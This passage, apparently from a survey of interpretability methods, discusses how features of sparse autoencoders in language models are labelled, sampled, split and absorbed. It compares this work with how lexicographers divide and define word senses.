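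| Passages shown to the labeller | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| From each level of the ranking | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (an unrelated label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Labels written from typical examples did better on two tests and worse on the third. The differences were small compared with the spread between features, and showing the labeller 40 passages instead of 10 raised the fuzzing and detection scores by about as much. Labels written from the strongest passages were better at ruling out text where the feature did not fire, but often missed text where it fired weakly.

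For some features, the choice of passages made a large difference. One feature fired most strongly on passages about buffers, and the labeller that saw only those passages described something that separates or protects. The labeller that saw random passages added *buff*, *buffs* and *Buffy*, the name of a television character, to the description. The second label scored 0.93 on detection, against 0.74 for the first. The random passages also contained *buffet*, *rebuffs* and the footballer Buffon, so "words containing *buff*" might have been a better label than either.

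With another feature, the strongest passages worked much better. They led to a label about food and events involving food, often with leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. The random passages led to a vague label about words near prepositions, articles and expressions of quantity, which scored 0.54 on detection, hardly better than guessing. The tests covered weak activations too, so the food label described the whole range better even though it was based only on the strongest passages. A labeller may mistake part of the pattern for the whole if it sees only the strongest passages, or miss the pattern entirely if it sees random ones.

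Paulo and colleagues point out that broader sampling would lose its advantage if they tested labels only on the passages that activate a feature most strongly. Their result therefore depends on treating weak activations as worth describing.

### How well a label fits weaker activations

Labels based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly would be good enough if its weaker activations were about the same thing. Templeton and colleagues checked this for four features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which they had labelled as the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They took about 1,000 activations of each feature and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the label fitted the text, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for text that the label cleanly identified. The researchers also checked some examples themselves.

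The labels fitted the strong activations very well and the weaker ones less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. The transit feature fired strongly on trains, tunnels and wormholes, and weakly on mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through.

The researchers offer several explanations. The model might use the strength of an activation to represent its confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is. The SAE might have failed to separate two features, or overlapping directions might be interfering with one another. The label might also be slightly wrong in a way that shows mainly at low strengths. A labeller would want to respond differently to each. If San Francisco landmarks are marginal examples of the same concept, the label needs only a small extension, but if the SAE has failed to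 separate two features, the label needs a second description. If the activations come from interference, the label might not need to describe them.

Templeton and colleagues chose these four features because they were easy to interpret, and did not present them as typical. The ratings also test only whether text that activates the feature fits the label. The researchers found it harder to test whether text that fits the label activates the feature, because they had no unbiased way to generate text about a concept. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages. In every language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation.

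They were not very worried about the poor fit at low activations. They had found that setting activations below a threshold to zero can make features more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. They also argued that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. If that is right, it makes sense to read the passages with the largest activations first.

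### A feature that fires 10,000 times

Whether the argument works depends on how many activations are weak. Suppose a feature fires 10,000 times in a body of text, 300 times (3%) at strength 10 on pattern A and 9,700 times at strength 1 on pattern B. Real features are messier but can be this lopsided. Parkhamchuk and Payne examined features of a small Gemma model and reported that lower-strength activations make up more than 98% of the total and look much noisier than the top ones.

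The 20 strongest passages are all examples of A. The top 100 are too, so sampling from the strongest 1%, as the labelling method PRISM does, would not help. A label for A would be wrong for 97% of the feature's activations.

A single A activation does matter more than a single B activation, because it adds ten times as much of the feature's direction to the SAE's reconstruction. But there are 32 times as many B activations. A's share of the total activation is:

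$$\frac{300 \times 10}{300 \times 10 + 9{,}700 \times 1} = \frac{3{,}000}{12{,}700} \approx 0.24$$

If a feature's effect on the model is proportional to its activation, the label for A describes about a quarter of what the feature does. If the effect grows with the square of the activation, A's share is 30,000 out of 39,700, or about 76%. If activations below 5 have no effect on later steps in the model, only A matters. To find out which of these is true, researchers have to change the feature's value and see what happens to the output, because they can't tell from reading passages.

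The evidence from Templeton and colleagues does not settle this. Their best-known interventions set features far above their normal range, such as ten times the maximum for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, so they reveal little about what an activation at a tenth of the maximum does. Their finding about reconstruction is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the SAE's reconstruction error is squared. Removing one activation of strength 1 typically adds only about a hundredth as much error as removing one of strength 10, so the reconstruction could stay good even if the weak activations affected behaviour.

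Reading typical examples has its own problem. The probability that a random sample of 50 passages contains no example of A is:

$$0.97^{50} \approx 0.22$$

Another 34% of samples contain exactly one example of A, which a labeller would probably dismiss as noise. So more than half the time, the label would probably describe only B. With 200 passages, the smallest sample Hanks recommends, the chance of missing A falls to about 0.2%, and the average sample contains six examples of it. Labellers usually read fewer than 200 passages. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, scores stopped improving at around 40.

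The usual compromise is *stratified sampling*, which divides the activations into bands and takes some passages from each. The choice of bands matters. Suppose someone ranks all 10,000 activations by strength, cuts the ranking into ten equal parts and takes five passages from each. The top part contains all 300 examples of A but also 700 of B, so its five passages still have about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of missing A. That is hardly better than a random sample, and a similar effect may be why Paulo and colleagues got nearly the same scores from their second and third methods. Dividing the activations by strength rather than by rank works much better here.

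| How the 50 passages are chosen | Average number showing A | Chance of missing A | Chance of missing B |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| The strongest 50 | 50 | 0% | 100% |
| 50 at random | 1.5 | 22% | almost 0% |
| 5 from each tenth of the ranking | 1.5 | 17% | 0% |
| 25 above strength 5 and 25 below | 25 | 0% | 0% |

The last method always finds both patterns, but it makes A look as common as B. The labeller needs to know how many activations each band contains, and the label should include this information, much as the entry for *shuffle* gave each pattern's share of the lines. The label might be "A when strong (3% of activations), otherwise B". If the weak passages have nothing visible in common, writing "no clear pattern at low strength" is better than broadening the description of A to cover everything.

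The lexicographer's negative filter could also help. A labeller that had read a random sample and described B could remove every passage that fits B and read the rest, which would all be examples of A. For a word, software can find the passages to remove by searching for a phrase such as *local authority*. For a feature, another language model might have to decide which passages fit the description of B, and its mistakes could hide some examples of A.

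### Labellers that write their own examples

Some recent labellers gather more evidence after proposing a first label. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an AI agent that tests and revises its labels. The agent writes 12 texts on which the feature should fire if the label is right, and 12 similar texts on which it should not. It runs the texts through the model, scores the label on seven measures, and uses the weakest results to revise the label. A lexicographer who wonders whether a fine can be called *generous* has to rely on intuition or ask other speakers, but the agent can run the sentence and see whether the feature fires.

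One feature's first label was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technical troubleshooting. After testing, all four revised labels were about informal French. For another feature, the agent could not choose between labels about code and equations and labels about medical or scientific writing, so it marked the feature as polysemantic.

The researchers compared each first label, which the model had written from the strongest passages, with up to four revisions. A revision ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, although the last figure covers only 60 features. These rates are less impressive than they seem, because a single first label is compared with several revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. That chance rate would be lower if the agent stopped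 early or its revisions were nearly identical. The French example is good evidence that testing can correct a bad label, but the win rates do not show how often it does.

An agent like this can also confirm a label that is badly incomplete. If it starts from the top 20 passages of the imaginary feature, it will write 12 examples of A, on which the feature fires, and 12 texts that resemble A but lack something essential, on which the feature probably does not fire. The label passes even though the agent never tested B. The agent is unlikely to write examples of a pattern it has not thought of, so it needs to start with some passages that activate the feature weakly. Its test texts may also be as unrepresentative as the examples lexicographers used to invent.

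Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent a way to sample passages that activate a feature at different strengths. They had first checked the labels that Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, produced for 50 features, and judged that 19 failed. Seven of these were too broad or too narrow, which they blame on using the strongest passages without weaker ones or counterexamples. Another seven described the input when the feature was about the model's output. The remaining five were wrong or hard to read.

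The agent could also write test sentences, including some meant to disprove its own hypothesis. One feature seemed to be about video, but it did not fire on the agent's sentences about music videos. The real pattern turned out to be recorded evidence.

On 27 features, however, the agent's labels averaged 81.6% across three tests, slightly below Delphi's 83.8%. Human experts, who could also test their own prompts and change the feature's value, scored only 67.6%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the tests penalise careful labels. For example, Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection, while a human label that also covered *thus far* and *to date* scored 59%. They suggest the extra conditions confuse the language model doing the scoring.

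That is plausible, but the researchers set the criteria by which the human labels were better and did not test those criteria independently. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated labels and scored all the labels, including the human ones. Scoring the same labels with a stronger model would help show whether the human labels were too complicated for the scorer or described the features poorly.

The scoring also affected what the agent did. In one run, it tested four theories about a feature, then tried 45 rewordings of the label to gain two percentage points, without gathering more evidence. It rarely used its tool for changing a feature's value, because the results did not improve its score.

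The agent cost between \$0.39 and \$1.70 per feature. EleutherAI's 2024 estimate for labelling and scoring GPT-2 features works out at less than a tenth of a cent each. Running the agent on ten million features would cost at least \$3.9 million, so for now it makes more sense to label every feature from a stratified sample of examples and use agents only for features that someone plans to rely on.

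## Features with several senses

Even a well-chosen sample of passages may not fit one description, so several research groups have tried sorting the passages before labelling them, as lexicographers do. The idea of using computers to separate mixed meanings is older than SAEs, and researchers first tried it on words.

### Separating the senses of a word

Language software of the 2010s often represented each word by a *word vector*, a fixed list of numbers computed from the words that tend to occur near it. *Tie* had only one vector, whether it meant an item of clothing or a drawn match. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, proposed that this vector is roughly a weighted sum:

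$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 \mathbf{v}_{\text{clothing}} + \alpha_2 \mathbf{v}_{\text{match}} + \cdots$$

Each vector on the right is the one a single sense of *tie* would have if that sense were a separate word. In their theory, the weight of a sense is its share of the word's uses, so a sense that makes up 3% of the uses has a weight of only 0.03 and is easily lost.

They tested this by inventing ambiguous words. They picked pairs of words at random, replaced both words in each pair with a single made-up word throughout a large text, and computed a vector for it. When they merged only ten pairs, the new vectors had a similarity of about 0.9 to the predicted sums, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity stayed above 0.7 even when they merged about 90% of the vocabulary.

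To find the senses of real words, they used sparse coding, a technique later adapted for SAEs. They searched for a set of about 2,000 directions from which each word's vector could be approximated by adding together at most five. For *tie*, the words nearest to the five directions were about clothing (*blouse*, *waistcoat*), sports seasons (*league*, *teams*), match scores (*goalless*, *equaliser*), electrical wiring (*cables*) and opera (*soprano*, *baritone*). Two of the five are about sport, and the researchers say the last one or two are often mistakes, as opera is here. Allowing more than five directions per word often captured further senses, but also added many directions that matched no sense.

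They also compared the method with people, in a test they called a police lineup. It used 200 words with 704 senses from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Students described each sense by eight related words, such as *nocturnal*, *wing* and *cave* for one sense of *bat*. The method or a person then had to pick out a word's true senses from a list of 20, most of which belonged to other words. When the method chose four senses per word, 65% of its choices were right and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who were not native English speakers did about as well. But the test only measures how well the method recognises senses that someone has already separated, among decoys that are mostly easy to rule out, so it does not show that the method would divide a word as a lexicographer would.

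In *xSense*, Chang, Chi and colleagues (2018) added the lexicographer's last step, generating a definition for each use of a word. On words from its training data, their system scored 40.0 for overlap with dictionary definitions, against 33.8 for a system that ignored the sentence around the word. On new words the scores were 12.4 and 12.0, so the advantage almost disappeared.

### Testing SAEs on ambiguous words

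An SAE does for a language model's internal state what sparse coding did for word vectors, so it should ideally have separate features for the senses of a word. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested this on 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half. The researchers ran GPT-2 Small on each sentence and noted which SAE feature was most active on the shared word. A good SAE would have the same top feature for both sentences only when the meaning is the same.

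Accuracy rose with the number of features, then levelled off at around 49,000, about 64 times the length of the model's internal state. From around the sixth of the model's twelve layers, words with different meanings were more likely to have different top features. Two newer types of SAE, which reconstruct the model's state better for a given number of active features, did worse than the basic type. The researchers based this ranking on the F1 score, which combines how often pairs with the same meaning share a top feature and how often pairs that share a top feature have the same meaning. F1 is a flawed measure here because an SAE with the same top feature for every sentence would score 0.67 without separating any meanings.

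The test also depends on someone's decisions about which uses of a word share a sense. It treats "space" as having the same meaning in "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth". An SAE with one feature for clearings and another for gaps would score lower, though many lexicographers would make the same division.

A feature can pass this test and still be polysemantic, because the test checks whether a word's senses activate different features but not what else activates those features. A feature for outer space that also fired on Korean text would pass. Minegishi and colleagues add that the most active feature may be unrelated to the word's meaning.

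There is also a theoretical reason not to expect perfect separation. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified SAE and proves that it recovers the original properties in full if they are extremely sparse, but not in general. The argument applies to the earlier example, in which French text adds to a number and dogs subtract from it. If a text is French with strength 1.0 and mentions a dog with strength 0.8, the model's number is 0.2, and the SAE gives French at 0.2 and no dog. A labeller who saw the French feature fire weakly on French texts that mention dogs might suspect a second sense, when the dogs are only weakening the French signal.

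### Five labels for each feature

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, sort a feature's passages before labelling them. Their method works as follows:

1. Run 512-token excerpts of web text through the model, average the feature's activation over each excerpt, and take 1,000 excerpts spread across the top 1%.
2. Use a separate model to turn each excerpt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
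3. Divide the excerpts into five groups with k-means, a program that puts each excerpt in the group with the nearest centre.
4. Show a language model the 20 excerpts in each group with the highest average activation, with the most active tokens marked, and ask for a label.

Like a lexicographer, PRISM groups the examples before describing them. According to Kilgarriff, lexicographers also rearrange the groups while working out what their members have in common, but PRISM labels the k-means clusters without changing them. It also has no separate category for excerpts that fit nowhere, so it assigns every excerpt to a cluster.

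The number of groups is always five. Kopf and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because a feature with one sense will get five similar labels. In one of their examples, nearly all of a feature's labels mention units of time. Fixing the number at five works as long as the labeller describes similar groups in similar words.

Research on words suggests that splitting should not be the default. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2026), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, tested programs that sort a word's uses into senses without a list of senses. Popular test sets contain too many words with several meanings, so the researchers built one with the proportions found in ordinary text. No program that worked without a dictionary beat the rule of putting all of a word's uses in one group. Language models that sorted the examples directly generally did worse than the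 specialised programs, and two Llama models tended to stop following the task instructions after about 300 examples. Using Wiktionary improved the results, but features have no comparable dictionary. Nobody knows what share of features have only one sense, so the one-group rule may work less well for features than for words, but a sorting method should still have to beat it.

The embedding is a more serious problem because it represents a whole excerpt of several hundred words, while the feature may fire on only one of them. The groups can therefore easily reflect the topic of the text instead of the cause of the activation. For the feature that fired on *buffet*, *Buffy* and the footballer Buffon, PRISM might well sort the excerpts into food, television and football, and then no label would mention the letters *buff*.

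The labeller also sees few weak activations. A neuron has some value on every excerpt, so its top 1% contains only strong activations. If an SAE feature fires on fewer than 1% of excerpts, its top 1% would include weak activations too, but the labeller sees them only if they are among the 20 strongest in their group.

### What PRISM's scores measure

PRISM's *polysemanticity score* is the average similarity between the embeddings of a feature's five labels. Despite the name, a low score means that the feature has many senses, although one sentence in the paper has the scale reversed. The score compares the labels, not the passages, so it can change with the labeller's wording. One co-author labelled and rated the groups for six features without seeing PRISM's labels. The ratings correlated well with the score, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only six features and a single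 rater who worked on the paper.

The *description score* tests the labels themselves. A language model writes ten texts to match each label, and the researchers compare the feature's activation on these with its activation on 1,000 unrelated texts. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a text written for the label activates the feature more than an unrelated one does. Guessing would give about 0.5. The table shows averages over about 60 features per model. The single labels come from two earlier methods, one for GPT-2 XL and one for the other models.

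| Label scored | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small SAE features | Gemma 2 SAE features |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best of PRISM's five | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Average of PRISM's five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Single label | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The best of five labels has an unfair advantage over a single label, and Kopf and colleagues ran two checks on GPT-2 XL that show how large it is. The best label scored 0.68 when they shuffled unrelated sentences into the groups before labelling, and 0.65 when they gave each neuron labels that belonged to other neurons. So choosing the best of five wrong labels is enough to match the single-label method's score of 0.64.

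PRISM's 0.85 is well above both checks, so at least one of its labels for a typical GPT-2 XL neuron describes something the neuron responds to. The average of 0.65 is no higher than the single label's score, which suggests that many of the other labels describe little. For SAE features, the results give no reason to prefer PRISM to a single label.

The SAE scores may be too low, however. The paper's AUC formula counts a tie against the label. SAE features are zero on most tokens and perhaps on many entire texts, so ties could be common. This might explain why the average for Gemma 2 fell to 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

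### Grouping by cause

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, group passages by what made the feature fire. They use *transcoders*, which are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce what part of a layer computes, to trace an activation back to earlier features and to the attention heads that carried information from earlier tokens. Two passages count as similar if they share many of these causes. If one passage has causes a, b and c, and another has b, c and d, they share two of the four distinct causes, so their similarity is 0.5.

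The grouping program does not need the number of groups in advance, and it can leave out passages that fit no group. The researchers also sample 100 passages from the whole range of activations, with weights that favour the less common activation strengths, so a band containing 10,000 activations supplies only about 1.6 times as many passages as a band containing 100.

In a small Gemma model, the researchers found an average of 1.05 groups per feature in the first layer, 4.5 in layer 7 and about three in layers 12 and 21. These averages are not counts of senses. For one feature in layer 12, the words that activated it showed no clear general pattern, even within a group. When the researchers kept only the tokens that had contributed to each activation, they saw that every activating word referred to something already mentioned or pointed out, often with *the*, *this*, *former* or *latter*.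 The feature had one pattern, which the model detected in several ways.

The method labels each group, then uses a language model to merge the labels into one. A reader of the merged label can't tell whether its parts are separate senses or examples of one pattern.

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) sort statements about passages instead of the passages themselves. Their labeller first writes a broad description of the passages that most strongly activate a neuron, then splits it into single conditions. A program groups similar conditions, and a language model rewrites a description for each group over several rounds, guided by its score. They found between two and three groups per neuron in two models, and around five in a third. Rewriting raised scores by about 0.05 to 0.10, but the main comparison is only with the same system without rewriting, so it doesn't show whether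 splitting helps. The method also reverses the lexicographer's order by describing the passages before sorting anything, and no later step looks for patterns that the first description missed.

### Two patterns or one broad pattern

OpenAI listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as "possibly monosemantic". PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. Kopf and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to several distinct concepts. But a neuron that fired on phrases like "a year's experience" could also get all three labels, if each label described a different part of the phrase.

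A *polysemantic* feature responds to distinct patterns, while a *broad* feature responds to one pattern that occurs in varied texts. Similarly, the word *pike* is ambiguous, while *hand* is vague. Kilgarriff suggests treating a word as ambiguous if its uses form two entirely distinct clusters, and as vague if the clusters are less distinct. *Let's Play Mono-Poly* (2021) uses a language model's internal representations to estimate how easily a word's uses divide. The stone and music senses of *rock* separate cleanly, but *book* as an object is harder to separate from *book* as its contents.

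Clean clusters are weaker evidence of separate senses in a feature than in a word, because a broad feature's passages can divide just as neatly by topic. It is safer to write down the competing explanations and find texts for which they make different predictions. For example, the invented feature from the first concordance table fired on *curdled*, *mouldy*, *rotten*, *off*, *soured* and *stale*, in four passages about food, one about failed talks and one about old data. The labeller could describe separate patterns for spoiled food and outdated data, or one broad pattern of things that have gone bad. A third possibility is that the feature responds to that vocabulary whatever the passage is about, since all six words can describe spoiled food. The table below shows where each explanation predicts the feature will fire.

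| New text | Spoiled food, and separately outdated data | Anything that has gone bad | Words for spoiled food, in any sense |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| The yoghurt was three weeks past its date. | Yes | Yes | No |
| The page still showed last month's prices. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Her passport had expired. | No | Yes | No |
| My brother is a rotten driver. | No | No | Yes |

Each explanation predicts a different set of answers, so a few texts of each kind could rule out at least two of them. The explanation with separate patterns is the hardest to confirm, because there may always be a common pattern that nobody has thought of.

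The agent that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built calls a feature polysemantic when two clearly different labels have similar support and neither matches or beats the other on every measure. The feature it flagged had labels about code and medical research, and also one about pharmacology and geometry terms with "compound or hyphenated scientific forms". The feature may respond to the form of technical words, which would cover all these topics. The flag shows only that none of the labels the agent tried was clearly the best.

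Sometimes the common pattern is in the model's output. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a feature that fires on words like *on* and on certain verbs, including *proposed* and *identified*. It mainly makes the model write phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on", which suggests a single function. A labeller who read only the passages where the feature fires might list prepositions and research verbs as two senses.

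### Labels that list several triggers

A labeller that cannot find a common pattern can list everything that activates the feature. Such a list often scores well even if it misses what the items have in common. Suppose the invented feature does respond to words for spoiled food, and that *rotten*, *mouldy* and *stale* account for 80% of its activations. The label "the words *rotten*, *mouldy* and *stale*" matches 80% of the passages where the feature fires and almost none of the passages where it doesn't. In a test with equal numbers of both kinds, it scores about 90%.

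Testing the label on fresh passages from the same source would not reveal the problem, because they would mostly contain the same three words. The researcher needs to test triggers that are not on the list, such as *rancid*. A label that states the rule predicts that the feature will fire on *rancid*, but the list predicts that it won't.

A false item in a label's list also barely lowers its score on a test with equal numbers of passages where the feature fires and where it does not. Suppose a feature fires on one passage in 1,000. Its label fits all of these passages but also lists an unrelated topic that appears in 1% of other passages. In a test with 100 passages of each kind, the false item causes about one mistake, and the label scores 99.5%. In 100,000 ordinary passages, however, the label fits the 100 where the feature fires and 999 where it does not. Its *label precision*, the share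 of passages fitting the label on which the feature fires, is only 9%.

Listing is still right for a feature with unrelated patterns, just as a dictionary gives *pike* two entries. The wording should show whether the listed items are unrelated or are examples of one broader pattern. "Spoiled food and outdated data" could mean either. A reader would expect the feature to fire on an expired passport if the label were "things that have gone bad, such as food and data", but not if it were "spoiled food; separately, outdated data".

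## How finely to divide, and labels shared by many features

Whether spoiled food and outdated data should share a label depends partly on the other features in the set. If another feature fires only on outdated data, a label that mentions both food and data will leave readers unsure which feature is which. Lexicographers face a similar choice with the senses of a word. They call it *lumping* when they treat slightly different uses as one meaning, and *splitting* when they treat them as separate meanings.

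### One sense of *knife* or two

Kilgarriff found hard cases such as *bean* in four learners' dictionaries. He also lists *charming*, which can describe a cottage or a host, and *disappear*, which can mean that someone has gone or that a thing cannot be found. The dictionaries' teams wrote for much the same readers but divided some words differently. For *knife*, the Cobuild dictionary has one sense for the weapon and another for the cutlery, while the Longman dictionary has a single sense for any object with a blade.

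Neither team made a mistake. The Longman definition covers every knife. But a diner who found a penknife at their place and no table knife could reasonably say "I haven't got a knife", which makes sense only if the word can refer specifically to cutlery.

Kilgarriff explains that each dictionary has an intended user and an editorial policy on lumping and splitting. A learner who only wants to understand a sentence can manage with "object with a blade". Someone translating into a language with different words for the weapon and the cutlery would need two senses. Considering the intended user rules out many divisions, but the four learners' dictionaries show that more than one can remain. The lexicographer then has to choose between them using editorial policy or their own judgement.

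Lexicographers can also avoid the choice by nesting narrow senses under a broad one. A nested entry for *knife* might read:

- **knife**: a tool with a blade and a handle
  - **a**: one for cutting food at the table
  - **b**: one for use as a weapon

Kilgarriff counted seven methods in the 1987 Longman dictionary for showing that two uses were neither clearly the same sense nor clearly different ones.

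### How training sets the level of detail

An SAE also lumps and splits, but its training doesn't take into account who will use the features. The level of detail depends largely on the number of features and the penalty on activation, λ, both of which researchers choose before training.

The three feature sets that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet show the effect of the first setting. The set of 1 million features had one for San Francisco. In its place, the set of 4 million had two, and the set of 34 million had eleven narrower ones. This is *feature splitting*. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it in terms of sets. If the broad feature fires on the inputs in $A$, and the narrow ones fire on those in $A_1$ to $A_r$, then

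$$A \approx A_1 \cup A_2 \cup \dots \cup A_r, \qquad A_i \cap A_j \approx \emptyset \ \text{ for } i \neq j$$

In words, the narrow features together cover the same inputs as the broad one and hardly overlap.

A larger set of features can also give rarer concepts a feature of their own. Templeton and colleagues looked for features for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had about an even chance of having one if its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of features that ever fired. In the largest set about 12 million features fired, so the threshold was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. The researchers found features in this set for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all.

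Lexicographers give a use an entry only if it is both frequent and hard to predict. This threshold resembles only the frequency requirement, so a rare concept may have no feature, however surprising it is.

The penalty λ matters too. *HiPACE* (2026) calculates when it is cheaper for an SAE to represent several related concepts by a single direction. Suppose that k kinds of fruit occur together, and that each adds a detail of size α to a shared "fruit" direction. Using only the shared direction loses these details, which adds $k\alpha^2$ to the squared error, but it saves k − 1 activations. If each activation costs λ, lumping is cheaper when

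$$\lambda(k-1) > k\alpha^2, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With three fruits and details of size 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. Splitting therefore gives a lower loss at λ = 0.3 and lumping gives a lower loss at λ = 0.4, even though the fruits are the same. The calculation assumes simple artificial data, and real SAEs will not switch from splitting to lumping so neatly.

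A split in the features therefore need not match a distinction the model makes. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with only two true features, in which 1,000 randomly constructed features had a lower combined error and penalty than the best set of two. In GPT-2 Small, they found a property with two possible values spread across at least ten features, each firing on a small group of prompts with no obvious meaning.

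Splitting can also remove the feature that someone wants to study. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a feature for punctuation marks that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks. No feature for punctuation in general remains, even if that is the category the model uses. Feature sets that are too small instead tend to merge concepts that often occur together, which researchers call *hedging*.

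Some splits do no harm. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for tokens beginning with a capital L and another for tokens beginning with a lowercase l. They note that either the pair or a single combined feature might be more useful, depending on the context. Kilgarriff says much the same about word senses.

### Broad features with gaps

Chanin and colleagues were more worried about an effect they named *feature absorption*, in which a broad feature remains in the larger set but does not fire on some inputs where a narrower one does.

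They discovered it by studying how Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, represents the first letters of words. For each letter they trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state, and looked for the SAE feature that matched it best. One feature in layer 3 seemed to fire on words beginning with S. It fired on most of them but not on *short*, although the model could spell the word. A second feature, which fires on *short* and its variants, was active instead.

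The "starts with S" information had moved into the second feature, the one for *short*. This feature's direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with the probe for S as the first feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much "starts with S" to the reconstruction. When the researchers set it to zero, the model's preference for S as the first letter dropped far more than when they removed any other feature. Removing it had little effect once they had taken the "starts with S" part out of its direction.

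The SAE's training loss explains why this happens. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" by two directions of length 1 at right angles. If each has its own feature and both fire at strength 1 on *short*, the activation penalty before multiplying by λ is 1 + 1 = 2. Alternatively, the feature for *short* can represent the sum of both directions while the S feature stays silent. The sum has length √2 by Pythagoras' theorem, so the penalty is only about 1.41. Both solutions reconstruct the input perfectly, so the second has the lower loss. Chanin and colleagues saw the same effect in a tiny SAE trained on four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature could occur only together with another.

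A broad word can have a similar gap. Kilgarriff mentions that *dog* can mean any canine or only a male one. A breeder who calls females *bitches* may use *dog* only for males, but will still understand the wider sense. The S feature has no wider sense, and its activation on *short* is zero.

Absorption is hard for a labeller to notice. The sampling methods in the earlier section on choosing examples all draw from passages where the feature fires, so none would include *short*. A test on random passages where the feature does not fire would seldom include it either. The label "words beginning with S" would look right, but its label precision would be lower than anyone realised. Chanin and colleagues point out that such gaps matter most when someone relies on a feature to detect behaviour such as deception. Where a gap is known, the labeller could add a cross-reference: "words beginning with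 S, except *short*, for which see feature 1085".

It is uncertain how common the gaps are. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had released, and it increased with the number of features and with sparsity. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rate at about 35% of the words that the probe classified correctly. But they caution that the measure relies on three hand-set thresholds, with no estimate of false positives. The measure covers only first letters, and it stops working from layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B because the model has moved the information to another token. It could also miss cases, since it counts absorption only when the main features do not activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates.

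### Broad and narrow features in one set

Several research groups have tried to keep broad features intact while adding narrow ones, much as a dictionary nests subsenses. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named their design after Russian nesting dolls. It puts the features in order and requires the first m of them to reconstruct the model's state without the rest, for several values of m. Training reduces the sum of the errors:

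$$\sum_{m} \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|^2$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first m features alone.

An example from a small model trained on children's stories shows why this should help. In an ordinary set of 300 features, one fired on *she*, *her*, *girl* and names such as *Lily* and *Sue*. In a set of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer fired on *Lily*, which had its own feature. Suppose instead that the feature for female words is among the first 300 in a nested set and the one for *Lily* comes later. The first 300 must also reconstruct the model's state on *Lily* without the later feature, so their reconstruction is worse if the feature for female words doesn't fire there.

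On artificial data with a known hierarchy, this design kept the broad features active in cases where an ordinary SAE turned them off. On Gemma 2 2B, it reduced absorption but made reconstruction slightly less accurate.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the layout of a dictionary. Each broad feature has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 subfeatures. Only one subfeature can be active at a time, and only when the broad feature is active. A feature for marriage has subfeatures for divorce, engagement and marriage itself, and a feature for question words has subfeatures for *what*, *where* and *who*. The design builds on earlier evidence that models represent "corgi" as the direction for "dog" plus a direction for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

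The hierarchical SAE had less absorption than a standard SAE and depended less on the language of the text. The researchers compared the eight most active features at the end of an English passage with those at the end of its French translation. On average, 8.4 features appeared in only one of the two lists, compared with 9.8 for the standard SAE; two lists with no overlap would give 16. Some features remained hard to interpret.

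Researchers supply the hierarchy in advance, as Shi and colleagues observe of the Matryoshka design, so the nested structure does not show that the model organises concepts this way. A strict hierarchy can also be awkward for concepts that belong under more than one heading. Muchane and colleagues found a subfeature for Stanford under "Bay Area", but Stanford is also a university. To represent it under both headings, the SAE would need two subfeatures, and nothing in the design would link them.

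### 101 features called "plural nouns"

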